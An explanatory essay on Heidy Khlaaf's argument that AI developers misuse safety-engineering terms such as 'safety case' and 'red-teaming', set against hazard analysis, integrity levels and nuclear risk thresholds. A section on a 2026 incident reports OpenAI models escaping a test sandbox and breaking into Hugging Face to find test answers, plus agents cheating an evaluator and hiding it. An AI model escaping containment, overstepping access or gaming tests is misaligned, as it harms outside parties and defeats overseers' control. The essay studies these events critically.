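# Heidy Khlaaf and AI Now on the misuse of safety-engineering terms in AI and national security

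## What safety engineers mean by safety

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. Since 2023 she has argued that AI developers use safety-engineering terms such as "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the tests that gave them their meaning. She and Sarah Myers West, a colleague at AI Now, call this "co-option" and argue that it speeds the adoption of AI by armed forces. Safety engineers, whose discipline is the older one in the dispute, try to keep nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons from killing people by accident. Understanding Khlaaf's complaint requires knowing how they work.

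Khlaaf came to AI from safety-critical software, which can kill people if it fails. According to the AI Now Institute's biography, she earned a doctorate at University College London in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and led safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants. At OpenAI she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. AI Now, her employer, calls the framework she developed there a de facto method across AI labs. She left OpenAI in 2021, according to The New York Times. She also directed AI assurance engineering at Trail of Bits, a New York security consultancy, where she led the cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

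She has made her case in three papers:

- Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wrote alone, for Trail of Bits. The paper sorts out the terms and proposes a way to assess the risks of AI systems.
- Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, examined military uses of commercial AI models. Meredith Whittaker, of the messaging organisation Signal, is a co-author of this paper only.
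- Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, brought the charge of co-option.

### The basic terms, on a water heater

A household water heater can illustrate these terms. This one has a sealed tank, an electric element and a software-controlled thermostat connected to the home network. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Overheated water in the tank is a hazard because it can scald someone or burst the tank. Risk combines the probability that the hazard leads to harm with the severity of that harm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), insists on considering both in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide aimed mainly at its new staff. Comparing a weekly lukewarm shower with a once-a-century burst tank by frequency alone would ignore how much more harm the burst tank can do.

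Khlaaf uses "threat" as a security term for an event that could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, such as an intruder logging in to the thermostat and turning it up. A threat can also count as a kind of hazard, as in this example, where the hot water would endanger the household.

Engineers have separate words for a mistake and its consequences. Usage differs between standards, and Khlaaf follows an international vocabulary for software engineering. If a programmer coding a water heater's thermostat types 90 degrees where the design specifies 60, the programmer has made an error. The wrong number in the code is a fault. If the thermostat then leaves the heating element on when the water passes 60 degrees, that is a failure, and "heating stuck on" is the failure mode. If the wrong number applies only to the holiday setting, the fault can remain in the code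 for years before someone uses that setting and the failure occurs.

People can get hurt even when nothing fails. Water hot enough to kill bacteria can also scald a child, even when the heater is working as designed. Safety engineers therefore start from hazards, because an analysis that started from failures would miss this kind of injury.

Safety means preventing a system from harming the people, environment or assets around it, including when it works as intended. Security means protecting a system from harm by its surroundings, usually by an adversary. Alignment, a term from AI research, means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human intentions or values. For the heater, the nearest counterpart to alignment is the requirement to supply water at the temperature the household wants. Khlaaf denies that meeting such a requirement amounts to safety.

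### From a list of hazards to a safety case

Safety engineers aim to reduce risk to a level that someone with the authority to decide has agreed to accept, because no engineer can show that a heater, for example, will never hurt anyone. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the international definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

The US Department of Defense sets out the procedure in *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The current edition dates from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Under the 2012 text, a team first looks for hazards in the hardware, the software, the way people operate the system and the place where they use it. The team records each hazard in a log that it keeps open for as long as the system exists.

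Next the team grades every hazard by severity and probability. Severity has four categories. "Catastrophic" covers a possible death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more, while "negligible" covers injuries that cause no lost workday and losses under $100,000. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level. A burst tank could kill, so it counts as catastrophic. If a burst is likely at some time in the life of a heater, the risk is high. If it is unlikely but possible, the risk is serious, and if it is improbable, the risk is medium. A hazard that could kill is always rated at least medium unless the team eliminates it, and the Department of Defense does not count training, warnings or protective equipment as elimination.

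Engineers should try remedies in an order that reflects the same distrust of warnings. The best remedy is to design the hazard out. The heater, for example, could warm water as it flows and have no tank to burst. Where that is not feasible, engineers change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe, perhaps with a smaller tank. The next remedies are engineered devices such as a relief valve, then alarms, and finally labels, procedures and training. A team should avoid relying on that last group alone where the accident could kill or maim. Before the system exposes anyone to the remaining risk, a designated official has to accept it on the record. For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also formally agree.

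British regulators expect risks to be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident is possible, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. People tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of some benefit, provided the site's operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

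The Court of Appeal set out the legal test in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). It weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and excused the owner only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. Between these extremes, the test favours spending more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, since that analysis rejects any measure that costs more than it saves. Under ALARP, a £20 valve that prevents £15 worth of expected harm may still be required, and the larger the risk, the more the cost can exceed the benefit. HSE acknowledges that there is no simple formula, and that accidents will sometimes happen even where a risk is as low as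 reasonably practicable.

Where a hazard needs a specific safeguard, engineers add a safety function, a part of the system that exists to prevent or limit that harm. On the heater, this could be a cut-off, separate from the thermostat, that breaks the circuit when the water reaches 85 degrees. Engineers then have to check it, a process the defence sector calls TEVV (test and evaluation, verification and validation). To verify the cut-off, they test whether it breaks the circuit at 85 degrees, as specified. To validate the heater, they find out whether it serves its purpose in real homes without unacceptable risk. A cut-off can pass on the test bench and still fail in a home, for instance if limescale from hard water coats the sensor and makes its reading lag behind the true temperature.

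Engineers present the outcome in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim in the heater's safety case might be that a tank in a private home will burst no more often than the agreed rate. The engineers would support it with narrower claims that they have found the relevant hazards, that the cut-off and relief valve deal with overheating, and that both work as reliably as required. They would back each of these claims with evidence such as the hazard log or test records.

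People who want approval will look for evidence in their favour, which is an obvious weakness of the method. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that practitioners have long dealt with this through "defeaters", claims that would undermine the argument if true. The claim about limescale is one, and the safety case has to rebut it. Regulators often base their approval on a safety case, and the approval covers only what the case covers, so a laundry that wants to run the same heater all day needs a new argument. AI companies have since used the term "safety case" for arguments that Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept as safety cases.

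### Safety integrity levels

The agreed level of risk also fixes how reliable the cut-off has to be. Take some invented figures. The thermostat sticks on once in 20 years of use, a tank that goes on heating always bursts, and society will bear one burst per 100,000 years of use, which comes to ten a year among a million heaters. The share of occasions on which the cut-off may fail is then

(1/100,000) ÷ (1/20) = 1/5,000 = 0.02%.

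Engineers call each occasion on which the cut-off has to act a demand, and they call the 0.02% its probability of failure on demand. The inverse, 5,000, is the risk reduction factor. A safety integrity level (SIL) sets a target range for the probability of failure on demand. There are four levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. Khlaaf and Myers West give the ranges, and multiplying them by 10,000 gives the expected number of failures in 10,000 demands.

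| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Expected failures in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 |

The heater's cut-off needs safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The strict end of SIL 4 is one failure in 100,000 demands.

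Testing alone can establish the lowest of these levels but becomes laborious at higher ones. To be 95% confident that a function fails in fewer than 10% of demands, an engineer needs 29 consecutive demands without a failure, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. For a limit of 0.01%, where SIL 4 begins, the engineer needs about 30,000. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the test demands resemble the real ones.

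Software is even harder to assess. The maker of a relay in the cut-off can measure how often relays of that type wear out, but software failures, Khlaaf points out, are systematic. The wrong number in the holiday setting will produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design will remove it. The Department of Defense likewise warns in MIL-STD-882E that engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software as they would that of hardware. It instead grades software by the severity of the accident the software could contribute to and by how much control the software has. Software that could cause a death, and that acts without leaving time for a safe intervention, calls for analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and for in-depth safety testing. If the team leaves that work undone, it must record the risk as high. Civilian developers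 reach a SIL for software in a similar way, by applying the increasingly rigorous techniques in standards such as IEC 61508.

It is therefore a mistake to look up an AI model's accuracy score in the table. Khlaaf and Myers West make this mistake easier by including a column headed "Safety", with 99.9% to 99.99% for SIL 3. Suppose a model watches the heater's sensors, labels each reading normal or dangerous, and cuts the power when it finds a dangerous one. If one reading in 2,000 is dangerous, a model that labels every reading normal is right 99.95% of the time, which looks like SIL 3, but it fails on every demand. Low scores can mislead too. A chatbot that gets one film date in ten wrong isn't performing a safety function, so no SIL applies to it.

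To assign a SIL to a model, engineers would need a specific hazard, a function the model performs against it, and good grounds for believing that the function will work when called on in use. Khlaaf conceded in 2023 that the last of these was the hard part, even for a conscientious team. Nobody could quantify the failures of machine-learning systems as engineers do for control equipment, and established techniques such as formal verification did not carry over, because developers decide how a model learns without determining what it will learn.

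## Why Khlaaf separates safety from alignment and from security

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, or something close to it. Khlaaf objected in 2023 that this usage lets developers "abdicate safety". They can show that a system does what they meant it to do and never examine what it does to everyone else. Her argument has five steps:

1. An aligned system is one whose goals and behaviour match what people intend or value.
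2. Engineers already have a name for a statement of what people want from a system. They call it a system requirement, so alignment is one kind of requirement.
3. A system can meet its requirements and still harm someone.
4. Safety means preventing harm, whether the harm comes from the intent itself or from a failure to carry it out.
5. So evidence that a system is aligned is not yet evidence that it is safe.

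Khlaaf's argument depends mostly on the claim that a system can meet its requirements and still do harm, which is hard to dispute. If a lender wants a model that turns away applicants from poor districts, a model that does so is aligned with the lender but leaves the applicants worse off. Better intentions would help, but Khlaaf expects complex systems with unknown failure modes to cause harm even when their specifications are well meant.

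An alignment researcher could answer that the applicants' values count too, and that a system aligned with everyone's values would hurt nobody. That definition makes safety follow from alignment, but it gives an engineer nothing to check. People disagree about values, and someone would still have to look for the harms, which is the purpose of a risk assessment.

A harder objection is that Khlaaf's own definition of safety covers some misalignment. A model that pursues a goal nobody intended is failing to meet its intent, and she counts such failures as safety matters when they cause harm. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) treated misalignment this way in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, which assessed Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. They listed "Alignment" as a source of hazards because misaligned AI may behave unsafely. Yet in 2023 Khlaaf wrote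 that alignment, as AI researchers define it, should not count as a subset of safety.

The two positions are compatible if alignment is one of several ways to reduce risk. Fixing a water heater that doesn't hold its set temperature reduces the risk, but a setting of 90 degrees is still unsafe. The objection therefore doesn't refute Khlaaf's conclusion that alignment cannot substitute for safety. But safety engineers still have to address misalignment, which may account for a larger share of a system's hazards the more the system acts on its own.

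### Looking outward and looking inward

Khlaaf separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety engineers study the harm a system can do to its surroundings, while security engineers study the harm that can be done to the system. Trail of Bits, her employer at the time, calls the two terms "not interchangeable" in *We need a new way to measure AI security*, a post announcing the paper. The lender's model can harm applicants without being attacked, so a search for attackers would miss the problem.

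The two aims can also conflict. A fire door that unlocks when the power fails lets the occupants out and burglars in.

AI researchers had borrowed methods from both fields, and Khlaaf thought several of them were suited to other purposes. One was failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had drawn on it in a 2020 proposal for auditing AI inside companies. FMEA works well for hardware, where engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it wears out, but software failures are systematic and have no such rate. FMEA also examines only individual components, so it misses harm that arises when every part works, whether from how the parts interact or from the purpose of the whole system. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for hardware components, as part of a wider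 assessment.

Khlaaf was also sceptical of scoring schemes from security. DREAD rates a threat on its damage, how easily an attacker can reproduce and exploit it, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software. Proponents of bug bounties for AI, which pay outsiders to report problems, wanted to use such scores to rank harms. Khlaaf objected that these schemes rate individual vulnerabilities, when many harms originate in the design, as with the lender's model, which has no vulnerability to exploit. She also rightly said that the scores are subjective, but the risk index she recommends instead also depends heavily on judgement.

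Khlaaf's objection to "red-teaming" is mostly about the word. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then updating the model. Khlaaf would call that boundary or stress testing, a legitimate way to look for unknown failure modes at the edges of a system's inputs. But it doesn't measure how well anyone would withstand an attack, and a customer who hears "red-teamed" may assume it does. In 2022, she and her OpenAI co-authors had listed "red teaming" as a way to verify controls on Codex, so in effect she was also correcting her own earlier usage.

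Khlaaf still sees one link between safety and security. A threat can count as a kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a security analysis. British infrastructure-protection officials call this approach "security-informed safety". Security specialists work out how someone could alter the lender's model, and safety engineers assess who would be harmed and how badly. The safety engineers also include harms that can happen without an intruder.

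This arrangement supports assessing safety and security together more than it supports merging them into a single field. A company that gave the whole assessment to its security team would probably learn a lot about break-ins but little about how its system affects loan applicants.

### The proposed method

Khlaaf's alternative starts by narrowing the question, because she considers it unproductive to ask whether a general-purpose model is safe for every conceivable task. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Makers of automated cars already state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the car should work properly, because a car that drives well on a motorway in clear weather may not do so on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf adapted the ODD to AI in general,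 with five categories. The right-hand column of the table gives her entries for a skin-cancer classifier.

| ODD category | What the assessors consider | Skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Human health |
| Users and agents | Users, the people whose data the model uses, data labellers, and the role of any human overseer | End user |
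| Vector | Where a hazard enters or spreads: sensors, data, the model, other software, the interface, deployment | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, religion and others | Race |
| Assets | Data, computing power, money, staff, equipment | Data |

Developers often reassure people that there is a "human in the loop". In the category for users, Khlaaf wants them to specify that human's role. The nine possible roles she lists include correcting the system, taking the blame for it and being merely a "warm body".

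A team with backgrounds in policy, safety, security, engineering and law then picks one application and works through all the categories and the ways they interact, including those where it expects no risk. The team lists each hazard in a table with its trigger, possible effects and a score. It then proposes remedies, which become safety requirements for the system. After the developers implement them, the team scores the hazard again and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains.

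In Khlaaf's example, the classifier's training data under-represents some groups. The trigger is the use of the classifier on a patient whose skin is not white, and the effect is a higher chance that it will miss a cancer or call it benign. A single accuracy score would not reveal this. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers, and the classifier finds 912 of the 960 on light skin and 20 of the 40 on dark skin. It has found 93% of all the cancers, but only half of those on dark skin.

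Khlaaf scores the hazard 2B on a hazard risk index. The 2 means "critical" severity, which covers discrimination that may lead to physical harm, and the B means "probable". Under the 2022 framework's decision rules, a 2B hazard is unacceptable, and the operator must stop and correct it immediately. A missed melanoma can kill, so a severity of 1, "catastrophic", would also be defensible, but 1B leads to the same decision.

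She left the columns for remedies and the new score blank. The developers could collect more images of dark skin, retrain the classifier and test it separately on each skin tone. If misses became "occasional" (a score of 2C) or "remote" (2D), senior managers would decide under the 2022 rules whether to accept the risk. The risk would become acceptable after a routine management review only if misses were "improbable" (2E). Alternatively, the developers could narrow the ODD and offer the classifier only for the skin tones on which it works well. That would lower the risk of a missed cancer but would exclude the patients already left out of the data, and it would depend on clinics respecting the restriction.

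The 2022 framework that this work builds on reversed the usual order of work. Engineers normally know roughly what a system can do before they assess its risks. Nobody knew that about Codex, so the team first tested its abilities and used the results to estimate probabilities. For instance, Codex struggled with specifications that involved four or more interdependent variables and could not handle requirements on the scale of an aircraft. The team therefore gave a rating of 1E, catastrophic but improbable, to the hazard that someone would use it to build weapons or aerospace systems, and recommended retesting as models improved. Khlaaf defended the same order in 2023 in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, submitted to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, but conceded that the full procedures of safety-critical industries would be too rigorous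 for uses that are not mission-critical.

The sample scores from 2022 depend heavily on judgement. Codex tended to add bugs to code that already had some. The team rated this hazard 2B and expected code-checking tools, targeted training and better documentation to lower it to 2C. That would move the hazard from "stop operations" to a decision for senior managers, but the sample table contains no measurement to support the change. For the weapons hazard, the team expected limits on how fast and how much code users could generate to lower the score from 1E to 3E. It is hard to see why slower access would make a weapon less deadly, and both scores lead to the same decision. In 2023, Khlaaf criticised the framework's hazard sources as too general to guide a systematic search, a gap that the ODD categories should fill.

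The categories don't provide a way to estimate how likely a hazard is. Khlaaf says this is beyond the scope of her paper and expects it to require new techniques from both machine learning and social science. This is a serious gap, because the team cannot tell whether a remedy has worked, or when to stop, without some idea of how likely the harm still is.

The gap is narrower for some systems than for others. A hospital can test a skin-cancer classifier on patients like its own and count the cancers it misses. But if the test includes only 40 cancers on dark skin, a measured miss rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 35% to 65%. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is unclear which cases to count. The operational design domain (ODD) helps by defining which cases the rate covers, but someone still has to measure the rate.

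### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A break-in during the summer of 2026 involved safety, alignment and security at once. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and had disabled certain safeguards to see their full abilities. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one for internal use only, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to McKerchar's analysis for the security firm Sophos, *When the attacker is an AI agent*, they were looking for the answers to the test. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had by then gone to the police.

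This was a security breach for Hugging Face and, in Khlaaf's sense, a safety failure for OpenAI, since its system had harmed somebody else. Whether it was also an alignment failure depends on what the requirement was. The models were trying to solve the test, as instructed, but nobody at OpenAI intended them to do it by breaking into another company. Khlaaf's 2023 argument uses "specification" and "intent" more or less interchangeably, but in this case they differed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means reaching a set goal in an unintended way. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that AI agents have a strong tendency towards it.

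According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg in September that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the models reached Hugging Face's data. A fair amount of evidence supports her. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers described the intrusion as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. OpenAI acknowledges that the guardrails it uses on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The improvements in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) include an ordinary measure, alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

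OpenAI's chronology also includes two warnings before the break-in. In May, agents communicated with one another through an internal software service in ways the company had not expected, and in early July they caused an outage. A team keeping a hazard log would have recorded both and could have acted on them.

The main evidence against her is that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Ordinary security cannot patch such a flaw in advance, but it can limit how far an intruder gets afterwards, which seems to be what her claim is about.

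The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, treated the same events as evidence about misalignment. Its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reported that agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel linked such behaviour to how developers train models and called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a route to losing control. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

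The two readings of what happened in July are compatible. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that permit it. If all three are necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the break-in. Khlaaf's remark is about the surroundings, while the panel worries mainly about the goal. The panel grants her point, describing neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson".

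Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think that the panel conceded too little. They argue that the system did not fail, because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced its rules weakly, which made a harmful shortcut the logical result. They fear that talk of misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. It need not, since a carmaker is responsible for brakes that stick, whatever the cause. And if the system did work as built and still harmed an outsider, it is the kind of case for which Khlaaf wanted a separate idea of safety.

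The incident also strengthens the case for bringing the fields closer together. Making a sandbox withstand attack is a security problem. It was also a safety problem here, because the attacker was the system being tested and the people who needed protection were outside the sandbox. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, wants assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it". OpenAI drew separate lessons for security and alignment in its technical report, then combined them in one plan with stronger isolation, more monitoring and changes to training. Such a plan is compatible with Khlaaf's framework as long as nobody treats success in one part as proof of success in the others.

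Khlaaf and the panel differ more over what comes next. She thinks the established methods are adequate for a case like this one. The panel doubts that today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand them and plan around them, and it has a point about safety engineering too. Safety engineers calculate failure rates on the assumption that a safeguard's test conditions resemble the demands it will meet in use. An agent that searches for the one condition in which the safeguard fails breaks that assumption. Security engineers are used to opponents who search for weaknesses, but not to testing a product that may become such an opponent. Settling the matter would require evidence from an agent that tried to get out of an environment where the ordinary precautions were in place and working. Khlaaf and the panel both say that OpenAI's environment did not meet that condition.

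## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if OpenAI had taken every ordinary precaution before the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, some chance of an escape would have remained. Someone would have had to decide whether that chance was small enough to go ahead. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in their 2025 paper that such decisions belong to the public and its institutions. They say that no public body has yet made these decisions for AI, so AI companies make them instead.

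They take their model from nuclear power, and in particular from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb on the Manhattan Project, then worked on commercial reactors and became a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr is useful to their argument because he wanted society to set limits on nuclear risk even during an arms race, and even though he thought President Truman was right to use the bomb.

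### Starr's division of labour

Risk tolerance is how much risk a society or person is willing to bear. A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act and below which they may accept the risk. Tolerance comes first, and it depends on people's values and how they perceive a danger, so no one can determine it by measurement alone. An engineer can tell a town that a proposed reactor would add one death a year per million residents, but it is up to the residents, and the legislators and regulators who act for them, to decide whether the electricity is worth that risk. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with the estimate, and he saw experts who also make the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

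Khlaaf and Myers West also use Starr's distinction between the individual and the societal, less convincingly. Today, individual risk means the yearly probability that one person dies, and societal risk means the probability of an event that kills many. Starr was instead comparing ways of weighing harm. On his individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, because each further day harms the same person more. A purely societal scale would count only the total number of days. Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces relied too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies mixed the two.

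The paper treats the modern terms as a formal version of Starr's and describes the militarism of US AI policy as a shift towards the societal, autocratic scale. But a regulator can limit societal risk in the modern sense without sharing the outlook that Starr distrusted. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed limits on both individual and societal risk, with extra weight given to accidents that kill many people at once.

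### The limits for nuclear power

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed two figures for a person's yearly risk of death from a plant. The upper bound was 10⁻⁴, or 100 deaths a year per million people, which he equated with the routine risks people normally accept. The target for designers was 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. He left a wide gap between the two because the estimates were uncertain.

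The second figure comes with an arithmetical slip. Starr's abstract equates 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat this. So does a 2025 history of the subject, the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The correct figure is

1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01.

An annual risk of 10⁻⁸ per person means one death a century among a million people, while 0.1 per million means one a decade. Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸, since *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), a RAND study of about 90 proposals, lists that as his goal. The slip doesn't affect the 2025 paper's argument, but a regulator who adopted 0.1 per million would allow ten times as many deaths.

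Solomon and Nelson's more serious complaint was that a plant could be 10,000 times as dangerous as Starr's target and still fall within his upper bound. They thought so wide a gap might cancel the benefit of having a number. They also found little agreement among experts, whose proposed limits on core melts ranged from 0.5 to 4,500 per million reactor-years. Limits that differed by orders of magnitude could have equally plausible justifications.

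The history is more complicated than the 2025 paper suggests when it says that Cold War risk analyses "cemented" accepted thresholds. According to the NRC history, Congress required "adequate protection" in 1954 and left the regulator to define it. Until 1975 nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of light-water reactors, the standard American type. Regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions about accidents, and on containment and distance from the public. The push for explicit goals became strong only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

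The process that followed does resemble the one Khlaaf and Myers West want for AI. The advisory committee treated the choice of criteria as mainly a social and political task, separate from the technical work of estimating risk. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops that included industry, universities and public interest groups, and in 1982 it published a draft for comment. The draft said reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people nearby already faced from other accidents. If other accidents killed 500 people per million each year, reactor accidents could add 0.5 deaths per million. The NRC issued its final policy in 1986.

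Besides supplying estimates, Starr, who worked for the utilities' research body, the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed the limits and a way to meet them. His scheme relied heavily on the owners' financial interest in not wrecking their plants. He wanted the NRC to check on the owners and to require protections such as containment, which shield the public but not the plant. AI companies now propose thresholds, as Starr did, but no public body has the power to reject them.

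### How "safety revisionism" works

Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for replacing established safety methods and terms with looser ones. It starts with the lack of a public limit on acceptable risk. Without that limit, a developer cannot show that a model is safe enough in the engineering sense, so it measures what the model can do or how well the model follows human intentions. Neither measure gives the probability that the model will harm someone in a particular use.

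The developer then presents the results under names such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". In defence, duty holders are responsible for managing risk, and these familiar terms may lead them to assume that a system has passed tests that nobody ran. If they approve it, the developer has in effect decided how many deaths are acceptable. This last step is the least documented, because the paper explains how the terms could mislead a duty holder but does not trace an actual approval to the terms.

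The authors think the new meaning of "safety" has also done political damage. In a February 2025 speech, US Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, starting with "reliable power plants". Power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering. The authors blame the AI field for separating the word "safety" from that engineering, although Vance might have dismissed restrictions on AI whatever they were called.

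Their main example is the use of the term "safety case" in two company frameworks. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, described "a robustness target set based on a safety case". The authors object that this is backwards, because a safety case shows that a system meets a target, and the target has to come from an earlier decision about risk. A heater manufacturer that derived the acceptable number of burst tanks from its own safety case would be both setting the standard and judging whether it had met it. They also object that DeepMind listed the safety case among its remedies, when the purpose of a safety case is to show whether the remedies are enough.

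The first objection is a little harsh, because engineers do calculate targets for individual safeguards, such as the 0.02% limit on failures of the heater's cut-off. DeepMind's "robustness target" could be such a target, since the company said it would depend on the model's capability and on where people used it. But the calculation has to start from an agreed level of harm, and DeepMind had none.

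In a 2023 document, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an "affirmative case" that its models would not autonomously try to "strategically undermine our safety measures" or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the claim includes no number and that the company had not defined "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously". Their criticism of the wording is hard to answer, because two reviewers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the claim was true.

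### Stand-ins for a threshold

One obvious standard for AI that does human work is whether it does the work more safely than people do. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An average can hide a lot, as it did with the skin-cancer classifier. But the nuclear precedent includes a similar comparison. In its 1982 draft, the NRC said that the societal risks of nuclear power should be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity. A comparison with human workers could likewise be one requirement among several.

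Companies have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards. One example is being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Defenders of these thresholds can reply to Khlaaf that for the worst accidents there is nothing better to measure. Nobody has a failure rate for AI-assisted pandemics, and collecting one would require pandemics to happen. If good tests show that a model cannot help make such a weapon, its users' intentions matter much less.

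Nuclear regulators reasoned similarly before 1975. They couldn't estimate the probability of an accident, so they put an upper limit on its consequences instead. Khlaaf and her OpenAI colleagues had themselves used tests of Codex's abilities to judge which hazards were likely. Khlaaf and Myers West grant that applying systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be constructive.

Nuclear engineers had few statistics on disasters, so they estimated the risk from the plant's design. According to Solomon and Nelson, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study implied that each person exposed had a 2 in 10 billion risk of early death per reactor-year. To do the same for AI, engineers would need failure rates for the model, and Khlaaf conceded in 2023 that nobody could supply them. Her own method therefore cannot yet produce the numbers that the 2025 paper faults companies for lacking.

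Khlaaf reasonably puts the burden of proof on whoever wants approval. If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough to pick military targets, it shouldn't pick them. But this works only where someone has to seek approval for a particular use. It doesn't help with a model that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it, or with criminals who don't seek approval. Those dangers depend more on the model's capabilities than on its intended use.

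Capability tests also become less reassuring as models improve. Once a model has a dangerous ability, preventing harm depends on its safeguards, and Khlaaf and Myers West cite repeated findings that safeguards developed through red-teaming are brittle.

Some safety engineers are trying to build stronger safety arguments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) proposes one approach, and Geoffrey Irving's *Safety Cases at AISI* (2024) describes the UK AI Security Institute's own programme. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that Habli's group tried to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but they object that the result contains no concrete thresholds and lets "AI advisors" judge which risks are tolerable. The objection to the advisors' role is consistent with Starr. The objection about thresholds is unfair to the engineers, who by Khlaaf and Myers West's own account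 have no right to set them.

### The dispute over extinction

In September 2026 the argument about acceptable risk turned to human extinction. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had been the first lab to publish a framework for catastrophic risks (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). A company can publish a framework whether the risk is 10% or 0.001%, and Khlaaf complains about this kind of reassurance.

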